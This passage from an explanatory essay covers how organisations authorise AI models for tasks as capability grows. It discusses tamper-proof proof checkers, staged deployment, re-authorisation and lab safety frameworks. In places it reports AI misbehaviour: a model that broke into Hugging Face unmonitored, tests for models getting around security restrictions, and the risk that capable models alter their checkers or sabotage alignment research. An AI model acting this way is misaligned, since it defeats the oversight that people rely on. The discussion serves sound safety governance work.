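Kulveit and colleagues' argument is hard to test because it concerns a society that doesn't exist yet. It is strongest if AI can replace people in nearly all work, and people might keep more influence through votes and property than it implies. But it does show a gap in any procedure that judges one use case at a time, including the five questions in the previous section. A legislature would have to consider all the uses together and could, for example, require a minimum number of human officials in the courts, the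 police and the benefits system, just as a hospital can set a minimum number of radiologists.

### Why some safeguards can keep up

Some checks do not weaken as models improve. Engels and colleagues first tried their method on a counting game in which two players take turns adding 1, 2, 3 or 4 to a running total, and whoever says 21 wins. A player who starts with 1 can always win by bringing the total to 6, 11, 16 and then 21. If her opponent adds 3, for example, she adds 2, so that each pair of moves adds 5. A more intelligent opponent has no better chance against her. In the experiment, models stopped improving at the game once they had found the best strategy.

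A proof checker has the same advantage, because an invalid step stays invalid however capable the model that wrote it. Greater capability only makes it more important to run the checker where the model can't alter it.

AI may also make such checks possible for more tasks. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team*, which tests what AI systems can do, reports that language models are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale. For example, the leap-year function from earlier could come with a proof that covers every year instead of tests for four. Such a proof needs an exact description of what the software should do, which is easy to write for leap years but hard for a hospital's records system.

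Interpretability also benefits from continued research. In October 2026 Anthropic described an improved tool for reading concepts that a model uses to reach an answer but may not write down. For example, to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a model may first have to identify Texas. The earlier tool averaged signals from many positions in a text, including very noisy ones. The new version groups similar internal states and largely discards the groups that give poor readings. In the researchers' tests, it found these intermediate concepts more reliably. The results are preliminary, and a list of concepts is far from a prediction of what the model will do next. But the tool could partly compensate when models no longer write out their reasoning.

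A hospital that counts only the risks of delegating will wait too long, because refusing to delegate can also harm patients. Suppose the hospital's 200 daily scans include two cancers, or 730 a year. If the current arrangement misses 10 percent of them and a new model would miss 5 percent, keeping the current arrangement means about 36 more missed cancers a year. A three-month delay for re-authorisation would mean about nine more. These figures are invented, and the hospital can't be sure of the new model's miss rate until it has collected evidence.

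### Keeping authorisations up to date

The simplest remedy is to authorise every use case again whenever the model changes. This fits the definition of a use case, but it can take a lot of work. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company can now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and has built automated tests to keep up.

A company that reviews 200 use cases after each of four model changes a year, at two days per review, would spend 1,600 working days a year, the work of about seven full-time employees. If 150 of these use cases rely on proof checkers, firm caps or other safeguards that don't depend on the model's ability, the company can test those safeguards once per model and review only the other 50 use cases individually. That would take 400 days a year, plus the time for the shared tests.

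A new model may fail in new ways, as OpenAI's long-running model did, so repeating old tests isn't enough. Reviewing only when the model changes misses changes in how people use it. An authorisation should therefore also expire on a fixed date or when the agent receives new permissions.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) argues that an agent's autonomy doesn't have to increase with its capability, because developers can choose the level of autonomy deliberately. A company can therefore give a new model the old model's permissions and decide separately whether to extend them. The new model may still do more with those permissions, but the company avoids increasing the harm through greater capability and broader permissions at the same time.

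Another remedy is to demand more evidence as capability rises, as in Hubinger's proposal to require better understanding of more capable models. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* applied a similar scale to safeguards. OpenAI could not deploy a model with High capability in a dangerous area until the safeguards were sufficient, and a model with Critical capability also needed sufficient safeguards during development. Astra is the first model that OpenAI has placed in the Critical category, for its ability to attack computer systems.

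Such thresholds only work if developers measure capability correctly. According to Constantin, OpenAI had underestimated what the model that broke into Hugging Face could do, so nobody was monitoring it. It would help to leave a margin for error by starting stricter safeguards well below the level at which a developer believes it needs them.

The framework's thresholds also require better safeguards, not better understanding. A newer proposal by OpenAI comes closer to requiring understanding. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) explains that developers would have to show adequate safeguards at each of a series of capability levels, and that the first check should concern how well people can monitor the model. OpenAI wants the rules to apply to all leading developers, because one that holds back alone can fall behind the others. The proposal doesn't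 specify the exact threshold or what would count as passing.

### Authorisation in stages

A developer can also release a model in stages and require a new authorisation for each. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes three stages. The main safeguards change from one to the next, as 日本時事新聞 reports in detail:

| Stage | Use of the model | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
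| Research | Training and testing in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Everyday work by staff, outside the isolated environments | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| External deployment | Use by customers and the public | Alignment, classifiers and later investigation |

OpenAI says it can't yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during research, so it trains its most capable models without internet access. Before a model moves to the next stage, it must pass a safety review of both the model and its safeguards. If the evidence isn't strong enough, the company may stop training or decide against release.

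Before deploying a model internally, OpenAI tests its alignment and how well people can monitor it. Some tests check for particular failures, such as getting around security restrictions. Others replay records of real work by the company's coding agent to see how the new model would have behaved. Once staff start using the model, it can reach the internet, internal messages, and the company's source code and infrastructure. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk and monitors all of the model's activity. Before a public release, OpenAI also reviews the alerts from internal use.

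The arrangement limits how many people a new failure can affect, and each stage produces evidence for the next. It works least well for internal deployment, where a model gains access to the company's systems before the fuller tests required for release. Outside testing comes later and only for the most capable models. OpenAI has a safety committee on the board of its foundation to oversee these decisions, but the company is still mostly judging its own model while under pressure to use it. A review before public release also comes too late to govern the model's use in alignment research, since the company can use it for that work before releasing it.

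OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes requiring evidence earlier. Developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. The eventual goal is a full safety case, an evidence-based argument like those used in aviation, but OpenAI treats this as an aspiration because new abilities can bring unexpected complications.

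Some people want to stop before the last stage. Mills reports, citing more than two dozen sources, that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer think their companies can safely release their strongest models. The staff are debating whether to keep future models for internal use, and some say the companies should stop training new ones.

This choice already exists on a smaller scale. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (August 2026) reported that Anthropic was heavily using an unreleased model for coding, agentic work and generating data. The company had no plans to release the model and said it routinely trains experimental versions for its own use.

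Keeping a model internal prevents outsiders from misusing it and limits the settings in which it can fail. But Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and the five running examples support this. A public release might mostly add tasks such as drafting letters and summarising files, whereas an AI company will want to use its best model to develop the next one. That is the hardest of the five tasks to check, and outsiders would have less chance to notice a problem. An internal-only policy therefore needs stricter rules for internal use, or it mainly protects the public from the less dangerous uses.

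### Verdicts that last and verdicts that expire

The verdicts on the five tasks depend on different things, so a new model affects them differently.

| Verdict | What it depends on | When a new model arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Delegate formal proofs | The proof checker, and people who read the theorem | It lasts if the model can't alter the checker |
| Require a true reason for loan refusals | What the bank owes applicants | It lasts, however accurate the model is |
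| Delegate loan approvals | A cap on lending, and independent decisions on everyone else | It lasts if the cap is secure and officers still decide for themselves |
| Delegate scan reports | One version's record, and radiologists who re-read scans | It expires, and the hospital starts a new record |
| Delegate servers with capped permissions | The caps, and the agent's isolation | The caps can stay, but engineers test the isolation and combinations of actions again |
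| Refuse full control of servers | Nobody can predict the model or undo its worst command | It lasts until somebody can do one or the other |
| Delegate the checkable parts of alignment research | Machine-checked proofs, and reviewers who can follow the experiments | Proofs last, but the verdict on experiments expires |

The verdict on experiments is the least likely to last. A model that is better at research is probably also better at sabotaging it, and its reviewers may not have improved. Before relying on a new model's experiments, reviewers should test whether they can still find errors that other people or models have deliberately hidden in similar work.

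A company may also become able to delegate tasks it once refused to delegate. If Railway's delayed deletion became standard and the company kept secure backups elsewhere, it could let an agent delete data that it previously had to keep out of the agent's reach. Better interpretability could eventually permit more, but so far the practical gains have come mainly from safeguards around the model. A company should therefore record its reasons for refusals as carefully as its reasons for approvals, so that it knows which new safeguard or discovery would justify reconsidering a refusal.
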